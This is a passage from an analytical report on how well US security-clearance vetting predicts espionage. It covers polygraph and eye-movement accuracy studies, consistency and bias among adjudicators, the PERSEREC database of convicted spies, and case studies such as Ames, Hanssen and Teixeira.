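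Collecting the missing data is better. Zimmermann and colleagues describe a study of learner drivers in which people who failed the theory test took the practical test anyway. This showed the researchers the true relation between the two tests, and a statistical correction did well when they checked it against that relation.

Researchers could score every clearance file on a common scale before the decision, then follow both the applicants who were cleared and those who were refused. They would have to measure outcomes that can happen in either group, such as fraud convictions or dismissal for misconduct. This would test whether the guidelines predict dishonesty in general, but not whether they predict espionage.

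### Spies nobody catches

Of the 400 betrayers in the example, 80 pass the screen. If nobody ever catches them, the government's records will show that the screen missed no one. As Wiskoff points out, nobody can document how much espionage goes undiscovered.

If security officers watch indebted staff more closely than others, they will catch a larger share of the spies who have debts than of those who don't. This uneven detection will make debt look like a better predictor than it is. Investigators could avoid the problem by re-examining a random sample of cleared people, equally thoroughly whatever their files contained. But at a base rate of one in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 people would include only one betrayer on average, and the investigators might not recognise that person.

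A method that ecologists use to count fish might give a rough estimate of the number of spies. Suppose counterintelligence officers find ten spies, a defector independently names eight, and two people are on both lists. The officers found a quarter of the spies the defector named. If they also found a quarter of all spies, there are about 40 (10 × 8 ÷ 2). But if some spies are easier to find by either route, the lists will overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate will be too low.

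### Thefts nobody attempts

Deterrence is even harder to measure because it leaves no record. Measuring it requires comparing groups that expect different amounts of scrutiny. An agency could phase in a new check, choose at random which offices get it first, and tell the staff there. But a new check also catches more misconduct, so recorded violations could rise while actual violations fell. The agency would need a measure that worked the same way in every office, such as an audit of computer logs for forbidden downloads. To study how vetting affects who applies, an employer could mention it in a random half of its advertisements for low-risk jobs and compare the applicants.

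Such experiments could detect a change in everyday rule-breaking, but betrayal is far too rare. Suppose vetting halved the rate of betrayal from one in 10,000 people to one in 20,000. A study would need about 470,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, even if every betrayal were discovered. If only one in ten were discovered, each group would need about 4.7 million people, which is more than the whole cleared population in 2019.

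## Controlled tests of lie detection and of adjudicators' consistency

Researchers can test parts of the vetting process, but they can't send real spies through it to see how many get caught. They can tell volunteers to lie and see whether an examiner notices, or give several adjudicators the same file and compare their decisions. They have tested lie detection far more than adjudication, although all agencies adjudicate and only some use polygraphs.

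### Why screening is harder than questioning about a known incident

A polygraph records changes in the body, such as heart rate, while a person answers questions. The examiner infers from the charts, and sometimes also from the person's behaviour, whether they are lying. The inference is uncertain because fear of being disbelieved can produce the same responses as a lie. The National Academies cite evidence that truthful people may look deceptive if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others already think they are guilty.

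When the questions concern a known incident, such as whether someone took a particular file home yesterday, both the examiner and the person being tested know what would count as a lie. Security screening has no known incident to ask about, so the examiner has to ask broader questions, such as whether the person has ever revealed classified information to someone unauthorised. An honest engineer who remembers a careless remark at a party may react strongly, while a leaker who has persuaded himself that the material was never really secret may stay calm.

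The National Academies found no sign that any agency had clear and stable criteria for judging answers to such questions. Screening job applicants is harder still, because the agency has to use answers about the past to predict what an applicant will do. Even if a polygraph could reliably show that an applicant had lied about taking drugs, the agency would still have to guess whether that made him more likely to spy.

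### The 2003 review

The best-known assessment of polygraph screening is a 2003 review by a committee of the National Academies' National Research Council. The committee estimated accuracy from 57 studies, all of which tested people about specific incidents. These were typically mock crimes, in which researchers have some volunteers commit a pretend offence and then deny it. The researchers know who is lying, but the volunteers have little to lose if caught.

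Four of the studies simulated screening by adding general questions after the incident. One evaluated the Test for Espionage and Sabotage, which the Energy Department used on its staff. But the liars still had a specific, recent incident to lie about, which a real spy might not have. Only one field study, which the committee considered flawed, directly addressed the accuracy of screening job applicants.

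Field studies use real cases, where the stakes are high but the truth is harder to establish. If a guilty suspect fails the test, the police may press him until he confesses, and the confession then counts as proof that the test was right. If a guilty suspect passes, the police may lose interest in him, and nobody may ever discover the mistake. The committee concluded that laboratory and field studies both tend to overestimate accuracy.

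It measured accuracy with an index on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The index can be read as the chance that a randomly chosen liar will produce a more suspicious chart than a randomly chosen truth-teller. Results from 52 sets of laboratory data were clearly better than guessing, but few came close to perfect.

The share of people an examiner judges correctly depends partly on how suspicious a chart has to look before the examiner fails someone, as the committee showed with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people, including ten spies. An index of 0.89 therefore doesn't mean that examiners got 89 per cent of people right, though popular accounts often treat the index as a percentage of correct verdicts. The blog post *How accurate are lie-detectors?*, for example, says that seven field studies had a median accuracy of 89 per cent.

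| Where the examiner sets the threshold | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal staff who fail | Failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | About 1 in 200 |
| High, to spare loyal staff | 2 | 8 | 39 | About 1 in 20 |

Both rows describe the same test, with an index of 0.90, which the committee thought was better than anyone should expect from a polygraph. Even with this test, an agency can avoid failing loyal staff only if it also passes most of the spies. The committee noted that the Energy Department and some other agencies fail only a small percentage of the people they test, and warned that such programmes will detect few serious violators who don't confess.

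The committee's estimates also apply only to people who haven't learned to beat the test. Certain physical or mental techniques apparently let liars pass under some laboratory conditions. Foreign intelligence services have the motive and money to train their agents in these techniques, so the studies may be least informative about the spies it is most important to detect.

The National Academies committee concluded that polygraph screening was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on. *A Comparative Analysis of Polygraph with other Screening and Diagnostic Tools* (Crewson, 2003), published in the American Polygraph Association's own journal, compared polygraph, medical and psychological tests using literature published between 1986 and 2001. In field screening, the polygraph's sensitivity was 0.59, compared with 0.79 for medical tests, so examiners would miss about four liars in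 ten. The 0.59 figure is itself uncertain, because the National Academies considered the research on polygraph screening "too limited to support any judgments".

### Confessions as a defence of the polygraph

The usual defence of polygraph screening is that it gets people to confess. The National Academies largely accepted this. They thought screening probably did prompt some admissions, deter some violations and discourage some bad risks from applying, though they based this on field reports and indirect evidence. If an applicant admits during the examination that he once sold documents, investigators can check his story whether or not the chart was reliable.

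But these benefits depend on people believing that the test works. People who know the research, or whose handlers know it, have less reason to confess. Agencies may also wrongly count it as a success when a question about espionage produces an admission about something quite different.

An agency could measure what the polygraph adds by giving a random half of its applicants an examination and the other half an equally long interview without the machine, then comparing what each group admitted. People also confess in ordinary interviews, so a list of admissions made during polygraphs can't show what the polygraph added.

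The committee advised that if agencies do use polygraph screening, a failed test should lead only to further investigation, never directly to action against the employee. The polygraph has no more accurate follow-up test, whereas doctors who use an imperfect screening test can usually check a positive result with a better one. The committee also worried that officials who trusted the polygraph too much would relax other precautions, leaving the agency worse off than if it had not used the polygraph.

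### Tests of eye movements

DCSA has been testing EyeDetect, a possible alternative to the polygraph made by the Utah company Converus. Infrared cameras measure a person's pupils and eye movements while they answer questions on a screen, and software turns the measurements into a credibility score. This takes the examiner's judgement out of the scoring, but the questions can be just as vague as in a polygraph examination.

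The most detailed public account is Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization*, which draws on budget documents. DCSA's National Center for Credibility Assessment began with laboratory experiments, and by 2022 it was testing the system at the Defense Intelligence Agency on staff in specialised training, with mixed results. The centre then commissioned Oak Ridge National Laboratory to develop a government-owned scoring algorithm, and Congress added $3 million for the work in fiscal 2023.

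A University of Maryland laboratory later oversaw field trials by Texas A&M University. The plan was to use questions relevant to the Texas–Mexico border and to test a different population from the one in the Oak Ridge studies. Changing the population was sensible because a formula that fits the people it was developed on often does worse on others.

Biometric Update gives no sample sizes or error rates for the Defense Intelligence Agency's "mixed" results, so they could be anything from promising with a few failures to barely better than guessing. In 2003 the National Academies found that no alternative had outperformed the polygraph, and these results are no reason to think that has changed. The budget documents for fiscal 2026 still mentioned collecting EyeDetect data in the field but listed no new money for it. As of 2025, ODNI's directives on reporting and adjudication did not authorise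 adjudicators to use eye measurements as evidence.

### Gaps in the files

Adjudicators work mainly from the investigator's file, so their decisions suffer if it is incomplete. GAO's *DOD Personnel* (2001), an audit of the Defense Department's decisions on Top Secret clearances, found that adjudicators had not consistently documented significant problems in people's backgrounds. Where they had not, a later reviewer would have had trouble telling whether the adjudicator had weighed a debt, for example, and accepted it or had overlooked it.

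GAO's *DOD Personnel Clearances* (2009) later examined investigators' reports for the about 3,500 initial Top Secret clearances that the department adjudicated in July 2008. It estimated that 87 per cent of the reports lacked at least one required document, most often verification of the applicant's employment. According to Government Executive's *Defense personnel security clearance information is incomplete, GAO says* (2009), 12 per cent had no personal interview, although an interview should be routine at that level.

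The government had been concentrating on speeding up clearances. Nextgov's *While security clearances speed up, quality lags, GAO says* (2009) reports that GAO officials at a House hearing that October praised the government's progress on delays but said problems with quality persisted.

Adjudicators decided these cases without all the required documents, but they may still have cleared the right people. Most applicants have nothing serious to hide, and a document may be missing only because a former employer never replied to the investigator. Either some of the required documents matter less than the rules imply, or the department was taking risks that its own rules were meant to prevent. To find out which, GAO would have had to compare the later conduct of people with complete and incomplete files.

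These audits are also weak evidence about the quality of investigations now, because they cover a period before DCSA and continuous vetting existed.

### Do adjudicators agree with one another?

The main American test of whether adjudicators agree comes from PERSEREC, the Pentagon's personnel security research centre. Carney and Marshall-Mies (2000), in *Adjudicative Guidelines and Investigative Standards in the Department of Defense*, gave 15 senior adjudicators 13 real cases, one for each guideline, with identifying details removed. The researchers chose complicated cases to make disagreement as likely as possible. Each adjudicator independently recommended granting or denying eligibility.

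Overall, the adjudicators agreed 81 per cent of the time. If this means that an average of 81 per cent of them sided with the majority, it is less impressive than it sounds, because the majority would have averaged about 60 per cent even if they had all tossed coins. At 81 per cent, two adjudicators picked at random would agree on roughly two-thirds of the hard cases, or somewhat more if the disagreement was concentrated in a few cases.

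The researchers also knew the official outcome of nine cases. The participants' recommendations matched it only 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. The official decisions were also judgements and may have been wrong, but the outcome for an applicant with a difficult file may well have depended partly on who read it.

Agreement on ordinary cases must be much higher, because adjudicators approve almost everyone. In 1998 the Department of Defense made nearly 400,000 favourable decisions on clearances and access to compartmented information, and denied or revoked about 3,100. Two adjudicators who each refused a random 0.8 per cent of applicants would agree on more than 98 per cent of cases but refuse almost entirely different people. A high overall rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence that adjudicators agree on whom to refuse.

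Carney and Marshall-Mies also asked roughly 300 adjudicators, judges and appeal board members to rate the guidelines. They rated the guidelines on money, crime, alcohol and drugs as most adequate, and those on foreign preference, mental health, outside activities and misuse of information technology as least adequate. The government has revised the guidelines twice since then, which may have fixed some of these weaknesses.

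For an experiment reported in *Judgements about loyalty*, Malmgren and Dahl (2025) recruited 58 people who conduct vetting interviews in the Swedish defence industry. Each interviewer read files on five applicants, each about eight pages long. The files differed only in the applicant's gender and any connection to another country. In each set, one applicant had ties only to Sweden, and the others had a connection to Britain, Germany, Brazil or Thailand through a parent, a spouse or their own birthplace.

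The participants first said whether a file contained anything that might be relevant to the security assessment. Swedish guidance treats foreign ties as relevant, though not as evidence of disloyalty. Four in five files included such a tie, but participants reported something relevant in only 48.3 per cent of them all. Some flagged a tie that others ignored, and there was very strong evidence that individuals differed in which countries concerned them.

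Participants then rated the applicants' loyalty on a seven-point scale. Some were consistently harsher than others, and those who had flagged a file as relevant rated the applicant about 0.8 points lower. All four foreign connections lowered the ratings. The estimates were lowest for Brazil and Thailand, but they were too uncertain to establish a difference from Britain and Germany.

These results may not apply directly to American adjudicators. Swedish interviewers have no formal scoring system, and 42 of the 58 participants were recruiters rather than security specialists. Participants received two cinema tickets for rating loyalty, and no real clearance depended on their ratings. But American guidelines also leave how much a foreign relative should matter to judgement, and the experiment shows how far experienced people can differ on this when everything else in the file is the same.

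### Racial and gender bias

Bias differs from random disagreement because it pushes decisions about a particular group in the same direction. Adjudicators can be biased and still agree with each other almost perfectly.

In *Assessing the Potential for Racial Bias in the Security Clearance Process* (2021), Piquado, Beaghley and colleagues at RAND tried to find out whether the American process is biased against Black applicants. They couldn't measure any disparity because the government doesn't record race during the clearance process. RAND later clarified that employers do collect this information when hiring, so researchers could in principle link the two sets of records.

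Without those data, Piquado and colleagues looked for places where bias could arise, of which debt is the clearest example. In 2019, financial problems made up 522 of the 1,144 reasons that DOHA, the Pentagon's hearings office, gave for denials. Black graduates leave college owing an average of $7,400 more than white graduates, and the gap more than triples within a few years. If such debt does little to predict whether someone would betray secrets, a rule applied identically to everyone could still reject Black applicants more often for no gain in security.

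Investigators may also interpret the same facts differently for different people, for instance by asking a Black applicant more questions about her loans. A later RAND report, *A Diverse and Trusted Workforce*, found that some wording in the forms and guidelines could also contribute to bias. These mechanisms are plausible, but neither report shows how often they affect a decision.

PERSEREC researchers then linked personnel and clearance records for 976,858 sailors, Marines, civilians and contractors who worked for the Department of the Navy between 2017 and 2019. *An Examination of Racial, Ethnic, and Gender Disparities in DON's Personnel Security* (Lo, Ciani and colleagues, 2023) reports that, among those under adjudication, 1.3 per cent of Black personnel and 1.4 per cent of white personnel received a statement of reasons. The rate was the same for men and women. The researchers found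 no conclusive differences in access suspensions, security incidents or final decisions either.

The one group that stood out was American Indian and Alaska Native women, who were about 21 per cent more likely than white women to have some kind of negative outcome. But the researchers made so many comparisons that one result like this could easily be chance.

Lo and colleagues suggest that the process is fair because it is standardised and adjudicators mostly don't know an applicant's race. That may be right, but the results are surprisingly even. Age and type of employment made almost no difference, and service members born abroad did no worse than others, although the guidelines tell adjudicators to consider foreign ties. The report also cites evidence that Black and Hispanic sailors and Marines were more likely than white ones to face recorded investigations and courts martial, which one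 would expect to cause some clearance problems. If the researchers had matched many people to the wrong clearance records, the errors would have hidden real differences between groups, though the report gives no direct sign that this happened.

A wider PERSEREC study the next year did find differences. It examined 437,162 people across the Department of Defense who went through adjudication in fiscal 2022, and another 42,962 involved in security incidents. Race, ethnicity and gender were related to how long adjudication took, whether people received a statement of reasons and whether the decision was favourable. The relationships were statistically significant but weak, so they explain little of any one applicant's outcome.

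Neither study can settle whether adjudicators treat people fairly, because refusal rates can differ between groups whose records differ, and can be equal even when adjudicators hold one group to a higher standard. A stronger test would compare how often cleared people in each group later have security problems. If adjudicators hold one group to a higher standard, its cleared members should have fewer problems, other things being equal.

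### Why consistent decisions can still be wrong

Reliability means that a test gives the same result when someone repeats it, or that two judges reach the same decision on the same file. Unreliable judgements can't predict much, because they depend on who happens to make them. Statisticians express this as a ceiling:

*highest possible correlation with later conduct = √(reliability of the judgement × reliability of the conduct measure)*

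If two adjudicators' ratings of the same files correlate at 0.5, a single adjudicator's ratings can correlate with later conduct at no more than about 0.71, even if the agency records that conduct perfectly. Disagreement on hard cases therefore limits how well adjudicators can predict betrayal in those cases.

Making adjudicators more consistent would raise the limit on how accurate their predictions could be, but it wouldn't necessarily make those predictions more accurate. PERSEREC credits automated adjudication with improving the consistency of clearance decisions, and software that follows fixed rules will treat identical files identically. But if the rules give too much weight to debt and too little to resentment at work, the software will make the same mistake every time.

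## Case studies of people who betrayed a clearance

Researchers can study spies only after they have been caught, by going back through their lives to see what an investigator could have known and when. This method is good for showing how a particular check failed. People often also use it to find out which traits make betrayal likely, but it is poorly suited to that.

### The PERSEREC database

The Pentagon set up PERSEREC in 1986, the year after the FBI arrested John Walker, a Navy radioman who had run a Soviet spy ring for nearly two decades. One of the centre's first projects was a database of American spies. *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992) analysed the first 117 people in it. By the fourth report, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), the database held 209.

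The database covers people convicted of espionage or attempted espionage. It also includes people who defected, died, retired quietly or pleaded guilty to a lesser offense when there was clear evidence against them. Researchers took the details from newspapers, court papers and books, and coders sorted them into categories.

Case studies leave out spies who haven't been caught and those whose cases are still secret. The number of public cases tripled in the 1980s, but PERSEREC's 2002 report on 150 spies attributes part of the increase to new laws and a greater willingness to prosecute.

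Of the 209 people, 138 held a clearance when they began, 62 did not, and the status of the other nine is unknown. Many of the 62 still depended on someone's clearance. Twelve had lost their access but remembered secrets or had kept documents, and 22 worked with an accomplice who had access or used to. The share without a clearance rose from 18 per cent of those who began before 1980 to 43 per cent of those who began after 1989. Herbig attributes the rise partly to the government prosecuting more kinds of offence, such as illegal exports of military technology.

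Of the 207 spies whose route into espionage is known, most (120) volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited 57, and friends or relatives recruited the other 30.

The table shows the percentage of people in each period who had each motive, calculated from Herbig's counts. A person can have several motives, so the columns add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Motive | Began 1947–79 (68 people) | Began 1980–89 (74) | Began 1990–2015 (67) |
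|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 60% | 78% | 55% |
| Loyalty to another country or cause | 25% | 24% | 45% |
| Grievance, usually about work | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| Wish to please someone | 9% | 16% | 33% |
| Recognition | 3% | 9% | 27% |
| Thrills | 15% | 14% | 7% |
| Coercion | 10% | 3% | 3% |

(The report's own summary says money was a motive for 28 per cent of the latest group. That is its share of all the motives recorded, not of the people.)

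Coders had to infer these motives from press accounts and from what spies said after their arrest, when they had reason to present themselves favorably. Coders also recorded more motives per person in the later periods, which would push up several of these figures. But the rise in divided loyalties remains when only each person's main motive is counted, from 13 people who began spying in the 1980s to 24 who began later.

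Coercion was the main motive for only five of the 209 people in the database, and all five began before 1980. That is surprisingly few, given that several of the adjudicative guidelines are partly about blackmail. Blackmail may be less of a danger than the guidelines imply, or vetting may have kept out the people most open to it. The database can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

Herbig is encouraged that the share of spies who spied for at least five years fell from 37 per cent in the earliest group to 18 per cent in the latest. But the data omit anyone who began in 2005 and was still undetected in 2015, so the latest group's spying is bound to look brief. Marta Velazquez, a lawyer for the US Agency for International Development, began working for Cuba in 1983, and the public learned of it only in 2013.

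### Few spies planned it when they applied

PERSEREC's 2002 report concludes that "very few" people apply for access to classified information intending to spy. Charney, a psychiatrist who has interviewed imprisoned spies, agrees in *The Psychology of Espionage* (2014) that people more commonly turn to spying later. Because of its finding, PERSEREC recommended putting more effort into people who already had clearances, and the government has since moved in that direction.

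In 2011, Benjamin Bishop, a 59-year-old retired Army officer, met a Chinese graduate student at a conference. He held a Top Secret clearance and worked as a contractor at a military headquarters in Hawaii. They became lovers, and he began passing her classified information about nuclear war plans and missile defence. The rules required him to report foreign contacts, and he did report her, but he changed her name to a man's.

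Cuba recruited Kendall Myers, a university teacher, in the late 1970s and told him to find a job with access to secrets. He joined the State Department, obtained a Top Secret clearance and spied without payment for about 30 years. His wife, who never had a clearance, helped him.

"Very few" also covers only the spies who got in and were later caught. Chinese intelligence officers paid Glenn Shriver, a young American, about $70,000 to apply to the State Department and the CIA, and the FBI arrested him in 2010 before he got a job at either. Nobody has published a count of others who have tried.

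### The critical-path model

Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, a 2015 article in the CIA's journal, tried to find a pattern in cases of espionage, leaking, sabotage and workplace violence. Their model has four elements:

- **Personal predispositions**, such as a drinking problem, poor social skills, a history of breaking rules or contacts with an adversary
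- **Stressors**, such as a bereavement, a bad performance review or debt
- **Concerning behaviour** that colleagues can see, such as rows, security violations or unreported foreign travel
- **A poor response by the organisation**, which may ignore the problem or handle it so harshly that the person becomes angrier

The risk of a hostile act grows as these accumulate, roughly in that order. Well-judged help can interrupt this progression at any point.

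One of the article's examples is Chelsea Manning, the Army analyst who sent WikiLeaks a huge collection of classified files in 2010. Manning had links to hackers before enlisting, went through a period of personal and professional stress, and posted a video of the inside of a secure facility on YouTube. The Army did too little about these warning signs.

The evidence for the model comes mainly from studies of offenders. In a 2010 study of 24 convicted American spies, 20 had problems with alcohol and seven had convictions for drink-driving. Other research from 2010 found that 78 per cent of insiders had at least one bad experience at work before they contacted a foreign government, and 92 per cent had one before they handed anything over.

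These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The count of bad experiences at work included a "stressful work environment", which most people in any large organisation could report. Nine of the 24 spies drank more while they were spying, so some of the drinking probably resulted from the espionage.

The last element also depends on hindsight. Doing nothing and abrupt dismissal both count as poor responses, so almost anything a manager does before a betrayal can look wrong afterwards. Later versions of the model allow stress and bad management to act at any stage, which is more realistic but makes the model harder to disprove.

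The model is more useful for advising managers than for predicting who will spy. Dismissed employees committed more than 80 per cent of the sabotage incidents in one study of critical computer systems. An employer can respond by cutting off people's access before dismissing them, without having to guess which of them are dangerous.

### Six cases

| Person | Worked for | Began | Discovered | What led to the discovery |
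|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Montes | Defense Intelligence Agency | 1985 | 2001 | A search for an unidentified Cuban agent |
| Nathan Laatsch (as alleged) | Defense Intelligence Agency | 2025 | 2025 | A tip to the FBI |
| Robert Hanssen | FBI | 1979 | 2001 | A file bought from a former Russian intelligence officer |
| Edward Snowden | Contractor at the National Security Agency | 2012 | 2013 | He identified himself |
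| Aldrich Ames | CIA | 1985 | 1994 | A search for the cause of lost agents |
| Jack Teixeira | Massachusetts Air National Guard | 2022 | 2023 | Secret documents circulating online |

Routine vetting didn't catch any of these people, but they are well known partly because the ordinary checks failed, so their cases make vetting look worse than it is. By contrast, Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994, failed a routine polygraph in October 1995. The CIA and FBI then looked into his travel and finances, and the FBI arrested him 13 months after the test. But PERSEREC counted at least six people who were screened and kept their clearances while they were spying.

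When vetting fails to catch someone, it helps to know whether the government lacked the relevant information or had it and didn't act. Collecting more data might fix the first problem, but it could make the second worse by making a good warning harder to notice among thousands of poor ones.

### Montes and Laatsch: little to find

Montes was already a Cuban agent when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. She met Velazquez in 1984, when both were students at Johns Hopkins University, and Velazquez recruited her for Cuba. According to Herbig, the two women went to Cuba for training in March 1985, travelling through Madrid and Prague on false passports. The training included practice polygraphs. Montes went on to become the agency's top analyst on Cuba.

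Her investigators would have had to discover a trip she took under another name. Shaw and Sellers point to other signs, such as her year in Madrid and her father's support for Puerto Rican independence, but thousands of loyal Americans have studied in Spain or have fathers with strong political views. Refusing clearances on those grounds would exclude many good analysts and catch hardly any spies.

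Little changed in Ana Montes's life after the Defense Intelligence Agency hired her, so checks for new debts or arrests would have found nothing. Searching her bag would have been useless too, because she memorised documents and typed them up at home. The best chance to catch her came in 1996, when a colleague told the agency's security staff that he suspected her. An investigator interviewed her and dropped the matter. The investigator remembered her four years later, when he heard that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent.

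Laatsch was 28 when the FBI arrested him in May 2025. He was a computer specialist with a Top Secret clearance and had worked for the Defense Intelligence Agency since 2019, most recently with the division that looks for insider threats. According to the FBI, he emailed a friendly foreign government that March, said he disagreed with the values of the Trump administration and offered it classified material. An FBI agent then posed as one of that government's officials. The FBI alleges that Laatsch copied secrets onto a notepad at his desk, smuggled the notes out and left a thumb drive for the agent in a park.

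If the allegations are true, his opinion of his employer changed, and criminal and financial databases don't record that. Software that monitors for large downloads wouldn't have detected his handwritten notes. His work may also have taught him what the monitors looked for. The tip revealed what he was offering to do, which was much better evidence than anything about his character.

### Hanssen and Snowden: checks nobody made

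Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 after working for the Chicago police, and began selling secrets to Moscow three years later. Little in his background would have worried an investigator. According to Shaw and Sellers, he later said that police corruption in two generations of his family had "lowered the bar" for him, but an applicant would not volunteer that.

In 2003 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI had never given Robert Hanssen a polygraph or required him to fill in a detailed financial disclosure form during his 25 years there. In 1990 his brother-in-law, another FBI agent, told a supervisor about unexplained cash in Hanssen's house and said Hanssen might be a spy, but the supervisor took no action. Hanssen later broke into a senior colleague's computer, but persuaded the FBI that he was exposing a security flaw.

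The most useful check on Hanssen would have been a simple review of the FBI's search logs. He repeatedly searched the bureau's case files for his own name and address to find out whether anyone suspected him. The system logged these searches, but nobody reviewed them. Meanwhile the FBI spent years investigating Brian Kelley, an innocent CIA officer who seemed to fit the profile of the spy it was looking for.

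Snowden's case is harder to judge, partly because people disagree about whether he betrayed anything. His supporters consider him a whistleblower, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the bulk collection of phone records he had exposed was illegal. But he gave journalists a very large number of classified documents that he had no authority to release.

Edward Snowden had worked for the CIA before he became a contractor. USIS, a private company, reinvestigated his background in 2011. A government review, which the Wall Street Journal reported in 2013, found that the investigators had not properly checked his account of a past security violation or an apparent trip to India, and had learned little from anyone who knew him other than his mother and his girlfriend.

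Snowden might have lost his clearance after a better reinvestigation, but it probably wouldn't have uncovered a plan to leak. The House Intelligence Committee says he began copying files in bulk in July 2012, a year after the check and two weeks after a reprimand from his managers. Snowden disputes the committee's account of him. He collected many of the files with a program that automatically searched the agency's network. The agency had software that could have detected this, but had not yet installed it at his office in Hawaii. Tighter limits on what a systems administrator could open would also have helped, whatever his motives.

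### Ames and Teixeira: warnings nobody acted on

Ames had a record of alcohol-related trouble before and after he joined the CIA. By 1985 he was getting divorced, planning to remarry and in debt. He needed about $50,000 and sold the Soviet Union the names of people who were secretly working for the United States. In an interview years later, which Herbig quotes, he said he had wanted the money because it showed he "was not a failure".

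There were therefore only a few months when noticing Ames's debt might have stopped him. After that he was conspicuously rich. On a salary of less than $70,000, he paid $540,000 in cash for a house and drove a Jaguar to work. A colleague reported his spending in 1989. An investigator found records of several large cash transactions, but the CIA moved the investigator to other work and accepted the explanation that Ames's wife came from a wealthy Colombian family. During a 1991 reinvestigation, investigators recorded that colleagues thought Ames lived beyond his means. He passed a polygraph that year, his second since he began spying.

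When investigators obtained Aldrich Ames's bank records, they found that he had often made deposits soon after meeting a Soviet diplomat. The CIA could have requested those records three years earlier. Modern credit checks might not have helped, because credit reports show what people owe, and buying a house without a mortgage would have made his report look better.

Teixeira was a 21-year-old computer technician when he shared hundreds of pages of secrets, including assessments of the war in Ukraine, with friends on the chat platform Discord. His school had suspended him in 2018 after a classmate heard him talk about guns and petrol bombs and make racial threats, and the local police refused him a firearms licence because of it. Background investigators learned of the suspension, but the government still gave him a Top Secret clearance. That decision was defensible, since it concerned things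 he had said as a teenager. But the Air Force's inspector general later found that nobody had told his unit what the investigators had learned.

His supervisors had more recent evidence. In September 2022 someone saw him taking notes on classified intelligence, and the next month he asked suspiciously detailed questions about it. His supervisors told him to stop. In January 2023 a colleague saw him reading intelligence that had nothing to do with his job. The inspector general found that some of his superiors had deliberately withheld some of what they knew, partly because they feared security officials would overreact. The FBI arrested him in April 2023.

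Any one of those reports should have led the unit to restrict his access. The unit could already see him breaking the rules, so it didn't need to predict his character. His job as a computer technician also didn't require him to read about Ukraine.

Reluctance to report colleagues extends well beyond one unit. In a 1994 opinion poll for PERSEREC, respondents were evenly split between reporting a colleague who broke security rules and first giving the person a chance to stop. Participants in later focus groups said they would report behaviour clearly connected to security, but were less willing to report drinking or marital problems. Herbig describes a follow-up study that drew up a short list of the most serious signs, such as taking classified papers home. Colleagues would have to report less under such a list than under the critical-path model, which covers all kinds of personal trouble.

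### Spies compared with whom?

Of the 209 people in the database, 68 (33 per cent) reportedly had trouble with debt before they began to spy. Herbig doesn't say how many of their honest colleagues had the same trouble, so this figure alone does not support the guideline on finances. Debt would be a strong warning sign of espionage if only 5 per cent of those colleagues had it, but it would not help an adjudicator identify spies if 33 per cent did.

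Studying spies alone can be misleading, as their clearance levels show. Of the 138 spies who held a clearance, 95 (69 per cent) were at Top Secret or above, compared with about a third of all eligible people in 2019. People with Top Secret clearances are over-represented because they have more valuable secrets to sell, not because the more thorough investigations they go through cause espionage. Debt or a grievance could also be common among spies for indirect reasons.

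PERSEREC's 2002 report found that 80 per cent of spies had shown at least one of the concerns in the adjudicative guidelines, but warned that these concerns can't predict espionage by themselves. If one person in 10,000 is a spy, as in the earlier example, and half of honest staff also have a concern, then only about one in 6,250 people with a concern is a spy. Nobody knows the true share of honest staff who have one.

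It would also be hard to compare spies fairly with their colleagues. After an arrest, FBI agents and journalists question the spy's former spouses, old friends and bank managers. Nobody investigates the colleagues as thoroughly, so their drinking and debts may never come to light.

The share of naturalised citizens among spies should be compared with their share among cleared staff, not the whole population, because agencies sometimes hire people for their knowledge of foreign languages and countries. Naturalised citizens made up 17 per cent of the spies in the 2002 report but less than 4 per cent of the American population. Foreign intelligence services also seek out people with foreign ties. They recruited 46 per cent of the naturalised spies, compared with 17 per cent of the spies born in the United States, who were much more likely to volunteer.

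Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers*, a Defense Security Service analysis of 148 spies up to 1998, comes closest to a published comparison of spies with their cleared colleagues, though only in a single sentence. At least 39 per cent of the spies had foreign relatives, which Fischer says is "substantially higher" than among cleared staff in general. The article gives neither the figure for cleared staff nor a source for it. In most of these cases the relative had nothing to do with the recruitment, and most of the relatives lived in or came from friendly countries. If the comparison is right, it supports asking about relatives, but not assuming that spies are recruited through them.

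The government could do much better with files it already has. Epidemiologists study rare diseases by comparing each patient with a few similar healthy people, so they don't have to follow millions of people for years. Researchers could take each spy's file as it stood at the last favourable decision and mix it with the files of four colleagues matched by age, agency, clearance level and period. Assessors who didn't know which files were the spies' would then score them all.

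With 138 spies and 552 colleagues, the study would have roughly an 85 per cent chance of detecting the difference if a third of the spies and a fifth of the colleagues had debt problems. It could also compare the two groups on grievances, drinking and foreign relatives, provided investigators had recorded them at the time.

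## Follow-up data on people who were screened

A follow-up study records what people do after they are screened, whereas case studies work backwards from known spies. The government could do such studies on a huge scale, since it now runs continuous checks on about 4.18 million people, according to DCSA's fact sheet for fiscal 2025. But it has published much more about how many alerts these checks produce than about what happened to the people concerned. The most informative follow-up studies come from outside the clearance system, in military recruitment, call centres and financial advice.

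### The pilots

In the autumn of 2013 the president ordered a 120-day review of how agencies vet their employees and contractors. The resulting *Suitability and Security Processes Review* (Performance Accountability Council, 2014) committed the Department of Defense to expanding its pilots of continuous evaluation. In March 2014 the department ordered a series of pilots with software called the Automated Continuous Evaluation System (Department of Defense, 2014).

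The pilots grew quickly. A Pentagon report to Congress from April 2015 put the number of military, civilian and contractor staff evaluated at about 100,000 (Edwards, 2016, in ExecutiveGov, summarising a blog post by Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists). Federal News Network later reported that the department planned to add another 500,000 people and bring the total to a million.

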